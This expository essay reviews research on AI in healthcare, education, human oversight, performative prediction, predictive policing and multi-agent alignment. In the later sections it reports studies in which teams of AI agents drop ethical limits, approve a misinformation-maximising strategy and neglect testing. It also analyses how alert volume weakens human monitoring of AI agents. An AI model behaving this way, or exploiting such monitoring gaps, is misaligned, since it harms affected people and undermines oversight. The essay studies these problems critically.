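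An earlier version of the study compared the system with doctors who could not consult search engines, textbooks or colleagues. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* reported that these doctors scored 19.9%. Although a hospital would usually send cases this hard to a specialist, the new comparison is fairer, and a gap of 47 percentage points is still too large to dismiss.

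Microsoft's simulation and the Oxford trial tested different things, so their results are compatible. The simulation shows how well the system chooses questions and interprets answers drawn from a complete case file, whereas a real patient may forget to mention a symptom. The physicians and the AI also worked separately, so the result does not show how well a physician would do with the AI's help. The Oxford trial shows how well ordinary people did with particular chatbots, but it provides little evidence of what the technology could do for someone who supplied all the facts. As EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out, the simulation did not establish patient outcomes, and a hospital study is to follow. That study could test whether the system keeps its advantage when used with patients and staff.

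### The same kind of tool in different schools

Three trials of AI tutors published in 2026 had very different results. In Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026), teachers led pupils in using a tutor based on Gemini for eight weeks. Maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, which is more than a year of typical progress and would lift a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. Stronger pupils gained the most.

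*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied 18 Tennessee middle schools that used the learning site Khan Academy with an AI tutor. Pupils seldom used the tutor, and the gains were small and similar to those from the site alone. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared sections of the same course across 30 instructors at a US university. Access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a median student to about the 36th percentile.

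Teachers may account for the difference. In Sierra Leone they made sure that pupils used the tutor, while in Tennessee the tutor was available but pupils mostly didn't use it. Low use can explain a weak result even if the product works. If one pupil in ten used a tutor that raised users' scores by 0.26, the average gain across the school would be only 0.026, which a trial could easily miss.

But low use cannot explain why grades fell at the university. One possible explanation is that students there let the tutor do the work that would have taught them the subject. The three trials also differ in nearly everything besides the teacher's role, including the product, the students' ages, the measure of success and what other help the students could get, so their results can't show which differences mattered. For example, a pupil with few textbooks probably has more to gain from any tutor than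 an American undergraduate does.

An earlier experiment, *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), compared different products within the same institution. Nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school received either an ordinary chatbot, a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers, or no AI. During practice, the ordinary chatbot raised scores by 48% and the hint version by 127%. In a later exam without AI, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. The hint version largely removed this harm.

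So the product can matter a great deal even when the school stays the same. Institutional arrangements are still the best available explanation for the low use in Tennessee, and they plausibly explain part of the gain in Sierra Leone. To measure how much they contribute, researchers would have to give the same product to similar classes and randomly choose which teachers lead its use.

### Supervising a machine that is usually right

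Patients and pupils use AI for their own purposes. A supervisor also has to notice when the AI is wrong. Psychologists studied how badly people do this long before language models existed.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examined the work that automation leaves to operators of industrial plants. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, but still leave people the tasks that the designers don't know how to automate. The operator also has to watch for faults, although experiments had shown that even a motivated person cannot monitor effectively for more than about half an hour when little happens on the display. Manual skill fades without practice, yet the operator has to take over when the plant is behaving abnormally and the most skill is needed. A good automatic controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can.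 Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person to intervene, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

Another problem is automation bias, which some judges show when they receive risk scores. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Some had an automated aid that was usually right and announced events that needed a response. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, although the other instruments showed it was wrong.

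These results complicate a common engineering argument for combining people with AI. According to *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026), a joint system fails only when the person and the AI both miss the same hazard, and their errors are different in kind, since a language model doesn't get tired or develop tunnel vision in an emergency. If the person misses 3% of hazards and the AI misses 10%, and the errors are independent, then together they miss:

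0.03 × 0.10 = 0.003, or 0.3%

This would be a tenfold improvement on the person alone. But a person who relies on the AI no longer misses 3% of the hazards that it overlooks. With the rate from the flight experiment, the figure is 41%, and together they miss:

0.41 × 0.10 = 0.041, or 4.1%

The person would have done better without the AI. The calculation assumes that people respond to every hazard the AI announces. The independent case makes the same error in the other direction by giving the AI's help its full theoretical value. Real combinations fall somewhere in between. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* cites clinical studies in which AI support cut diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%, and recommends having the AI check cases alongside the doctor instead of taking over a step. That arrangement should help keep the AI's errors independent of the doctor's.

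*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the largest survey of the evidence, combined 370 results from 106 experiments. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either. When the AI was better, adding a person usually made the result worse. For example, in one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%.

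This is probably because people who know a subject well can tell when to overrule the machine. Combinations of people and AI also did relatively better at creating content than at making decisions. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks, so if the pattern holds, adding a person will now lower accuracy more often. Bean and colleagues cite two examples from medicine in which the AI did best alone. Radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and physicians diagnosed only slightly better with a language model than without one.

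A supervisor who lowers average accuracy from 90% to 88% may still be worth having if the remaining errors are less serious, or if somebody needs the authority to stop the machine. Most of the experiments measured neither the seriousness of the errors nor the need for that authority.

### Responsibility without control

An organisation may also keep a person in the loop so that there is somebody to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Elish (2019) named this role after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a failure and so protects the technology and the company behind it, even if that person had little control over what happened.

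One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let coolant escape, but a light in the control room indicated that it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. Early accounts put much of the blame on the operators, who had relied on the light.

In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at a phone and later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors decided not to charge the company. Federal investigators also blamed the driver's inattention, but they listed Uber's poor supervision of its drivers and its lack of measures against complacency among the contributing causes. The design was also at fault because it relied on one person watching an uneventful road for hours, which Bainbridge had warned against 35 years earlier.

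In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) used this kind of evidence to criticize public policy. Of the 41 policies he surveyed, some forbade fully automated decisions, some stressed that officials could overrule an algorithm, and some required the official's involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require. Worse, he argues, the policies make it easier for a government to adopt a flawed algorithm, because a human reviewer appears to take care of the flaws.

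Green proposes "institutional oversight" instead. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and provide evidence that its plan for human oversight works. The public could then review the case before the agency was allowed to go ahead. This puts the burden of proof on the organisation that chose the system rather than the clerk who uses it. However, as with the court's risk score, the existing human process should have to meet the same standard.

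### Control and oversight

"Human oversight", which laws such as the European Union's AI Act require, can mean several jobs. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish control from oversight. Control is operational and takes place before or while a system runs, to prevent failures. Oversight takes place afterwards or at the level of policy, to detect failures, repair them or give people an incentive to avoid the next one. For example, a bank employee who must approve a payment before it leaves exercises control, while an auditor who checks a sample of last month's payments exercises oversight. The auditor's check can prevent further losses only if someone acts on the findings.

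Which kind of control is adequate depends on how fast the system runs and whether anyone can undo the harm. Banks can often reverse a fraudulent payment, so catching it a day late is still useful, but nobody can undo a drug overdose. A car's fuel injection runs too fast for a person to supervise, so engineers build limits into the machine and prove beforehand that they hold. Real-time supervision can also fail when the system is slow if the supervisor can't foresee an action's effects, as often happens when AI changes the code of a complex program.

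Whether a safeguard counts as control or oversight also depends on the system boundary. Manheim and Homewood describe an automated production line with a human inspector at the end. If the inspector is part of the system, the factory has a control that stops faulty products from leaving. If the system is only the machinery, the inspector provides oversight. They accept either description, as long as the factory writes down which risk the inspection covers, what it needs to work and how it could fail.

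People who use or supervise an AI system need to be able to detect its failures. A person who can only approve a result the computer has already determined adds what Manheim and Homewood call "a veneer of human oversight". They want developers to explain why their supervision is sufficient for the risk, since a person's presence doesn't show that it is.

### A hundred and nine alerts

Even a supervisor with real authority has to deal with false alarms. Suppose an AI agent takes 10,000 actions in a day, 10 of them harmful. A monitor flags 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, and a person reviews every alert.

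real alerts = 0.90 × 10 = 9

false alerts = 0.01 × 9,990 ≈ 100

The reviewer gets about 109 alerts, of which 9 are real. Most are false, even though the monitor correctly classifies 99% of harmless actions, because harmless actions are far more common than harmful ones.

The reviewer soon learns that most alerts are false alarms. Dismissing all 109 without reading them would be correct 92% of the time. There is also good evidence that people overlook rare things even when looking for them. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, a task like screening luggage. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when only one in a hundred did.

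Reading alerts is a different task, so those rates are only illustrative. The table below applies them to the original system, to a safer agent with the same monitor, and to the original agent with a stricter monitor that flags 80% of harmful actions and 0.1% of harmless ones.

| | Original | Safer agent | Stricter monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions per day | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Alerts per day | 109 | 101 | 18 |
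| Share of alerts that are real | 8% | 1% | 44% |
| Real alerts that the reviewer misses | about 16% | about 30% | about 7% |
| Harmful actions stopped | 7.6 of 10 | 0.6 of 1 | 7.4 of 10 |

Making the agent ten times safer reduces harm, but it hardly reduces the reviewer's workload and makes the reviewer less reliable, a numerical example of one of Bainbridge's ironies. A monitor that is stricter about what it flags detects 80% of harmful actions by itself instead of 90%, but the monitor and reviewer together stop nearly as many as before, with a sixth as many alerts. A team that tested only the monitor would have seen the drop in detection and might have rejected the change.

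### Designing the supervisor's job

Engineers can reasonably reply that most of these failures come from bad design, and that they can design and test supervision like any other part of a system. For example, they can adjust the threshold in the table or the number of reviewers. If a review takes 55 seconds, one person can review the original 109 alerts in an hour and forty minutes. At a million actions a day, the same monitor would produce almost 11,000 alerts, enough to occupy about 21 people for eight hours each. Three reviewers could read only about a seventh of those alerts, so a company that employs only three has in effect decided to leave the rest unread.

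Some designs send a person only the cases that are difficult for the machine. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025) describes an automated guard for AI agents that search for sources and write reports. The guard checks each stage of the work and calls for human review when its confidence is low. Over 828 test cases, it called for review 45 to 94 times, depending on the underlying model, mostly about the sources the agent had collected. Each review took just under a minute, so all of them together took at most an hour and a half.

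The reviewers disagreed with the guard only once or twice in each run. This could mean that the guard was nearly always right, even when unsure, or that the reviewers tended to go along with it. The reviewers also never see the mistakes that the guard makes confidently. The paper acknowledges that when one model asked for less help than another, this could reflect either better judgement or overconfidence. A simple way to find out is to mix in cases with known answers, including some that the guard has confidently got wrong. Airports do something similar when they add images of fake weapons to X-rays of real luggage, which measures how attentive the screeners are and gets them used to seeing threats more often.

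The interface also affects how much people rely on an AI's advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several interfaces that make people think before accepting the advice, for example by having them decide for themselves before seeing it. People followed wrong advice less often with these interfaces than when the AI only explained its recommendation, but they liked these interfaces least. A company that chooses its interface by user satisfaction is therefore likely to choose one that encourages automation bias.

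The strongest evidence that careful design can work comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In MASAI, a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), an AI system scored one group's mammograms for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read most of that group's mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores. Radiologists using the AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual method. Their false positive rate was slightly higher, at 1.5% compared with 1.4%, and they did 44% fewer readings.

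The AI in this trial changed where the radiologists focused their attention, but a person still looked at every image. The researchers compared the whole arrangement of software, staffing and thresholds with existing practice, at the scale a health service would use. This is close to the evidence Green wants agencies to produce before they rely on human oversight. Repeating the trial for every product would be expensive, but a hospital could run a smaller version before giving its nurses a new urgency score.

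A good test result applies only while the test conditions hold. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a self-driving car whose safety plan relies on a passenger taking the wheel if heavy rain blocks its sensors. The plan may work for years, then stop working when a parent sends the car to collect a child from school, because no one in the car can drive.

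## How AI systems and society change each other

A system that passes a test can also change the conditions it was tested under, as when defendants change their answers in response to a risk score. Selbst and colleagues call this the ripple effect trap, and computer scientists have modeled part of it mathematically.

### Predictions that change the outcome

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome it was meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Acting on a prediction can also make it wrong, as when a navigation app predicts that a road will be clear and drivers fill it. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) describes a job centre in Bavaria that offers training to people with a high predicted risk of long-term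 unemployment. If the training works as intended, the prediction turns out to be wrong.

Developers usually deal with changing outcomes by retraining the model on newer data. Suppose the number of defaults per 100 loans follows this rule:

defaults = 10 + k × predicted defaults

Ten borrowers would default anyway, and each predicted default causes k extra defaults through higher interest rates. The bank predicts zero defaults in the first year, and in each later year it predicts the number it observed the year before.

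| Times retrained | Prediction if k = 0.5 | Prediction if k = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 22 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 36.4 |
| 4 | 18.8 | 53.7 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 74.4 |
| 6 | 19.7 | 99.3 |

When k is 0.5, the predictions settle at 20, because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. When k is 1.2, each correction causes a rise in defaults larger than the correction itself, so the predictions keep growing and soon exceed the possible maximum of 100 defaults per 100 loans.

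A predictor is performatively stable if retraining it on the outcomes it produces would leave it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if no other predictor would have a lower average error after people had reacted to it. In symbols, θ stands for the model's settings, D(θ) for the cases that arise once people react to that model, and ℓ(z; θ) for the loss, or error, on a case z:

stable: θ* minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases from D(θ*)

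optimal: θ* minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases from D(θ)

The search for a stable model compares all candidates on the same data, while the search for an optimal one evaluates each candidate on the data it would produce. Predicting 20 defaults is both stable and optimal because its error is zero.

Stable and optimal predictions can differ when outcomes are uncertain, as in this example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues' biased coin. A bank has two equally large groups of borrowers. In the riskier group, the chance of default is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the prediction exceeds 50%. In the safer group, it is 30% minus a fifth of the amount by which the prediction falls below 50%. For the riskier group, the stable prediction is 75%, and 75% do default. The optimal prediction is 83%, although only 77% default. Its average squared error is still slightly smaller (0.183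 instead of 0.188), because exaggerating the risk makes the outcome more certain and so easier to predict. The optimal model therefore minimizes the bank's prediction error but makes the riskier borrowers default more often than the stable one does.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if:

ε < γ / β

The sensitivity ε is the most the data can shift per unit of change in the model. The smoothness β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the model or the data change. The convexity γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, which determines how sharply the error rises as the model moves from its best setting. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the default example with squared error, β and γ are both 2 and ε equals k, so retraining converges if k is below 1.

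Without this condition, retraining may never settle. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of an outcome that is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half, and 1 otherwise. With each retraining, the prediction switches between 1 and 0, and this continues forever. An app that sends all its drivers to whichever road was empty yesterday has much the same problem.

Even a stable and accurate predictor can do harm. When the bank's prediction settles at 20 defaults per 100 loans, its error is zero, but ten of those defaults happen only because of the predictions. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that Perdomo and colleagues do not consider the case in which nobody uses a model, so their framework cannot define the effect of introducing one. Here that effect is the ten extra defaults, which the bank would miss if it monitored only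 accuracy.

*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) objects to searching for an equilibrium at all and argues that institutions should respond to these effects through continuous engagement. This is sensible, since k is unlikely to stay the same for long. But institutions still need to know what to monitor, and the mathematics shows that a k of 1.2 is far more dangerous than a k of 0.5, even though the first year's figures are identical.

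### Patrols that produce their own evidence

Predictions can also change the records without changing the outcome. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies software that uses crime records to decide where to send police. In the paper's simplest model, one officer covers two areas. Each day the software picks an area at random, with odds proportional to the number of crimes on record there. If the officer finds a crime, the software adds it to the record, which makes another visit to that area slightly more likely. The software gets no new data that day about the other area. The model assumes that the officer finds crimes at their true rate and that patrols do not deter anyone.

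Suppose a police visit uncovers a crime 10% of the time in area A and 11% of the time in area B. Ensign and colleagues want patrols to match each area's share of crime, so A should get 47.6% of patrols and B should get 52.4%. Instead, the software ends up sending every patrol to B.

The reason is easiest to see if the software starts a fresh record every 1,000 days. If the officer visits each area 500 times, he finds 50 crimes in A and 55 in B, which are the right proportions. The software then sends 476 patrols to A and 524 to B. Each visit to B still finds more crime, and B now also gets more visits, so its share of recorded crimes rises, and its share of patrols rises again. The ratio of B's patrols to A's grows by a tenth with every update, and after 25 updates B gets 92% of them. Even if the two areas have the same crime rate, the software doesn't reliably divide patrols equally, because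 the long-run split depends on chance and on the crimes that happened to be on record at the start.

Ensign and colleagues correct the data by discarding discovered crimes in proportion to how heavily the police patrol the area. Suppose area A gets 900 patrols and area B gets 100, and the police find 90 crimes in A and 11 in B. The software discards 90% of A's crimes and 10% of B's, which leaves 9 and 9.9 on average. These are in the same ratio as the 10 and 11 crimes found per 100 patrols, so the software can learn the true crime rates however uneven the patrols are.

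Crimes that residents report also weaken the loop, because they do not depend on where the officer went. If reported and discovered crimes have equal weight and residents report crime at the true rate, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives area A 46.4% of patrols, close to the correct 47.6%. In a simulation based on drug crime in Oakland, California, patrols were split between the two areas with the most recorded crime, and the top area should have received 56.7% of them. With discovered crimes alone, it received all of them. The correction brought its share close to the right level. The correction also worked on PredPol, a commercial program, although the results were noisy, and it required changing only the program's input data.

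Sociotechnical critics have long argued that police records show where officers went as well as where crimes happened. Ensign and colleagues modeled this problem mathematically and found that software using such records to assign patrols can keep sending officers back to the same areas regardless of the true crime rates, even if no officer is prejudiced. They derived a correction but warn that it may fail if reported and discovered crimes do not reflect the true rates. In a simulation of Bogotá, the software predicted fewer hot spots in districts where victims reported a smaller share of the crimes they suffered, whatever the true crime rate. The goal of matching patrols to crime is also open to dispute, because it leaves out how officers treat residents.

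In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore. They compared the newer PredPol software with two versions of hot-spot policing, an older method that sends officers wherever recorded crime is densest. PredPol was the most accurate in 87.5% of scenarios and had the smallest racial gap in patrols in 62.5%. But its patrols became less evenly spread across neighbourhoods in every scenario. This also happened with the older methods, though less often.

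The direction of the bias depended on which crime records PredPol used. When it used only records of aggravated assault, patrols drifted towards Black neighbourhoods, but with all crime records they mostly drifted towards White ones. The drift slowed or reversed at times as crime patterns changed. The two-area model is therefore a good reason to test for a feedback loop, but a city would need its own data to find out which residents the loop affects.

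### Well-behaved agents in badly behaved groups

Two feedback loops that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. Suppose two banks lend to the same borrowers, and each default that either bank predicts causes 0.6 extra defaults. If only one bank used predictions, its predictions would settle at 25 defaults per 100 loans. When both banks use them, the combined effect is 1.2 extra defaults per predicted default, and the predictions never settle, even though neither bank has changed its model. Stability does not "compose", meaning that a system can be unstable even if each part is stable on its own. Several researchers say that alignment does not compose either, so AI systems that are aligned individually may not be aligned as a group.

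*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu et al., 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of agents built on the same model, giving both the same tasks. In ten consulting tasks based on cases in which US agencies had taken action against companies, the agents wrote a business proposal. For example, one client wanted to increase a regional bank's profits. Countrywide Financial had increased its own through discriminatory lending, which led to a $355 million settlement. A language model graded each proposal for business value and for compliance with ethical principles from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how its Claude models should behave.

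The other two tasks involved writing software. One program recommended news articles from a collection in which false stories attracted more views. The other decided, on a limited budget, which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers measured ethics by the share of false articles in the news task and the share of missed cases in the sepsis task.

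With Claude Opus 4.1, teams of agents did better than single agents on business goals but worse on ethics. On the consulting tasks, single agents scored 2.92 points higher for ethics on a scale from 1 to 7. Some of this gap arose because single agents refused more often, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score. Without refusals, the gap was 2.27 points. People who rated 74 of the proposals also scored single agents higher, with an average of 0.72 compared with 0.38 for teams on a scale from 0 to 1.

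The transcripts suggest how this happened. When a manager agent divided up the work, it often left ethical limits out of the instructions for each part. Agents that raised concerns by email got no reply, and the others stopped writing to them. In one software run, an agent proposed an evaluation strategy that maximised misinformation. The reviewing agent had written a more balanced algorithm but approved the proposal anyway.

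Shen and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows how much lower the teams scored than single agents for ethics, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendations | 0.142 | 0.142 |

The gap nearly disappeared on two kinds of task and didn't change on the third. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap with two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, but these were a poor test because GPT-4.1 scored low for ethics even as a single agent and GPT-5-mini struggled to send emails in the right format. The study also used crowdworkers rather than ethics experts as human raters. The experiment shows that good behaviour can fail to carry over to a team, but not how often this happens in real companies.

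Better models have not reliably solved the problem. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of one manager and eight programmers on the software tasks. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. On news recommendations, the same model had the smallest gap of the five models tested, at 3 points.

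The sepsis task makes it hard to say what counts as misaligned because the agents couldn't follow both of their instructions. They were told to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching the required 27 cases would cost at least $1,445 per patient, while staying within budget meant treating at most 14 patients and missing at least half the cases. A team that missed many cases may have been following the budget instruction. Srinivasan and colleagues use the single agent's choice as the standard, which is reasonable for a comparison but doesn't make that choice correct.

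They attribute most of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to discover that it harmed patients, and to try to fix it. Accounting for these three behaviours removed 84% of the average gap, though they explained the news results less well. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help. The best remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety, with authority to change any agent's code, and to give every agent a written safety specification. On the sepsis task, this brought the teams back to the level of single agents.

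A similar failure occurred in the Durham coal mines, where each group on the conventional panel met its own target but the panel as a whole ran late. A programmer who stays within an assigned task is usually doing the right thing, and an agent that rewrote everyone else's code without permission would be dangerous in another way. The problem was how the team divided the work, and changing that division largely fixed it.

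Groups of AI agents can also go wrong without dividing up any work. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports experiments in which 50 copies of a model chose between two opinions. Copies of Gemma 3 27B settled on one opinion when they started evenly split, but from other starting splits they could conform to the opposite one. Copies of Llama 3.1 8B did not do this on the same question. The paper defines any departure from a group's natural preference as misalignment, so the experiments are better evidence about conformity than about harm.

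### Großmann's case against solving alignment

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) draws on several of these findings to argue more broadly that alignment is ill-defined, that nobody can guarantee it in general even with a clear definition, and that a guarantee would still not make society safe. Großmann mainly disputes the belief that researchers can solve alignment once and then safely continue developing AI.

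Calling a system misaligned whenever it leads to harm relies on hindsight and explains nothing. Großmann imagines that an AI had invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. People at the time would probably have considered that AI aligned. If Transformers later caused a disaster, people judging by results would have to call the AI misaligned, although nothing about it had changed. Großmann proposes setting the target for alignment in advance, much as courts judge negligence by what was knowable at the time. Someone would still have to choose that target, and people would disagree about the choice.

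This shows that alignment is relative to a stated standard, which is a much less serious problem than alignment having no meaning. Shen and colleagues, for example, could measure compliance with a published document whether or not everyone agreed with it. A more serious difficulty is what Großmann calls "performative target shift", in which an AI system changes the values by which people judge it. Suppose the rule for defaults instead describes how many minutes of angry video a viewer wants each day: 10 to begin with, plus half of whatever an app serves. An app that keeps adjusting to the viewer will settle at 20 minutes and satisfy the viewer completely. More data on satisfaction won't settle whether the app has done well, because that depends on whether the original 10 minutes or the later 20 should count as what the viewer wants.

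Großmann's second claim rests partly on proofs that no general method can verify alignment. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) explain the basic idea in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. Suppose a program, the checker, could correctly tell whether any given AI always behaves acceptably. A programmer could then write an AI that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The checker would be wrong about that AI, so no perfect checker can exist.

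A developer needs to verify only the system it plans to release. Melo and colleagues point out that developers can build systems from parts with proven properties, and can also put a safety filter around any model that is certain to finish its calculation. The filter's guarantee holds if someone can write the rule for judging the model's outputs. In practice, however, developers train large models rather than assembling them from proven parts. Approving each output separately also does not guarantee how an agent that runs in a loop will behave.

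Other proofs show that a task is difficult rather than impossible. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that checking the robustness of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. "Complete" verification tools can in principle settle every case but may take too long, while "incomplete" ones are faster but sometimes give no answer.

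Engineers still verify particular networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest among 13 verification tools. A typical question is whether any small change to a given image could make a network label it differently. A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer, gets nothing if it runs out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. Ladner and colleagues nevertheless call verification an open problem. A proof about image labels is also far from a proof that a chatbot will do no harm.

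Worst-case results can also exaggerate practical difficulty. *Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) gives the example of deciding whether two networks of points and lines have the same structure. No known method is fast for every pair, but almost all pairs are easy. This is less reassuring for AI developers when an attacker chooses the case. Developers can avoid system designs that are impossible to check, but attackers will look for the worst input they can find. A proof about all possible systems therefore matters less in practice than a proof about all possible inputs to a released system.

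A small failure rate is not always acceptable. If a chatbot fails once in a million uses and people use it 100 million times a day, it fails 100 times a day. That would be tolerable for wrong train times but not for fatal medical advice. Großmann is right that nobody can promise alignment in every situation, but much can still be done to make failures rarer and easier to reverse.

The claim that alignment is insufficient is the best supported, with evidence that includes Ensign and colleagues' work on patrols and Shen and colleagues' work on teams. Großmann gives the example of a small hacking group that, without AI, would give up on an unfamiliar computer system. An AI could explain the system, interpret its logs and adapt some code. Each answer might be permissible on its own, but together they could make the attack possible. AI can also make harmless actions so easy that they overwhelm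 an institution, as when a public office that expects dozens of comments receives hundreds.

Großmann acknowledges that none of the group studies shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned at the start. Srinivasan and colleagues' remedy also suggests that designers can sometimes restore good behaviour at the group level. Großmann would reply that someone then has to restore it again when the group meets other groups, customers and laws. This is plausible and is a reason to keep testing at each level, but it doesn't show that the tests must fail.

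The argument also applies to the institutions that Großmann wants to strengthen. People disagree about what a good court is, nobody can guarantee that a court will always decide well, and good courts are not enough to make a society just. Yet few people would conclude that improving courts is misguided. Großmann's argument is a good reason not to certify an AI system once and then leave it alone, and Großmann accepts that alignment remains an important way to control risk. But the argument doesn't help much in deciding how much to spend on better models and how much on better institutions. That depends partly on how well institutions can manage AI's effects, and people who see AI as a "normal technology" expect institutions to manage them.

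### How much of society fits in a control model

Control engineers can estimate a hidden state from measurements, but not when different states produce the same measurements. Suppose one district has 200 crimes and residents report half of them, while another has 400 and residents report a quarter. Both have 100 reports, so the reports alone can't show which district has more crime. A survey that asks residents whether they have been victims of crime could, but it would cost money.

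The strength of people's reactions is also hard to measure. In the first default example, the bank could estimate k from its own history. When it predicted zero defaults, there were 10, and when it predicted 10, there were 15, so k appears to be 0.5. But if a recession caused another five defaults in the second year, the same calculation would give a k of 1, and the bank would wrongly conclude that its predictions would keep rising without settling. An engineer would normally vary the input at random to separate the effect of the predictions from that of the recession. The bank would then have to charge similar people different interest rates at random, and courts could hardly decide whom to jail that way.

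Some experiments are acceptable, such as a Los Angeles trial described by Semsar and colleagues, in which an algorithm chose the patrol areas on some days and human analysts chose them on others. The researchers found no significant difference in the racial pattern of arrests, but they did not examine where patrols would concentrate after long use, when a runaway loop would become visible. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of the field, includes research on estimating performative effects without random trials and on competing predictors whose interaction can become chaotic.

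People may also change how they react once they understand the model. Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same predictor always produces the same distribution of outcomes, no matter how often people have encountered it. But borrowers who learn which facts raise their interest rate will behave differently the next time, and a legislature may ban the use of those facts. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) proposes using methods from biology and physics to model how people and AI evolve together. The problems it lists as unsolved include changing laws, the variety of people and AI systems, and the weak link between theory and real data.

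Simulation avoids experimenting on the public. *FairSense* (2025) simulates a model and its surroundings to see whether the model's decisions become less fair over time, and includes predictive policing as one of its cases. Such simulations help compare designs under the same assumptions and find feedback loops that testing the model alone would miss. They are less useful for forecasting, because the programmer has to decide how people will react. In Baltimore, changing which crimes were in the data was enough to reverse the direction of the drift.

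A simpler precaution is to make a few decisions without using the software's predictions. In Ensign and colleagues' two-area model, an officer who chose an area by coin toss each day would learn the true crime rates without any correction. A real police force could assign one patrol a day this way and use only those visits to check the software. If a visit uncovers a crime 10% of the time in one area and 20% in the other, detecting the difference reliably would take about 200 random visits to each area, or a little over a year. Detecting a difference between 10% and 11% would take about 80 years, but a difference that small is a poor reason to patrol the two areas differently.

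## Organisations as part of the control system

A police force that sends out one random patrol a day to check its software must also decide who reads the results and who may change the software. If nobody has those jobs, the patrols produce measurements that nobody uses to correct the software. System safety treats these responsibilities as part of the control loop. Engineers developed system safety during the twentieth century, as aircraft, nuclear plants and other systems became too complex to make safe one part at a time.

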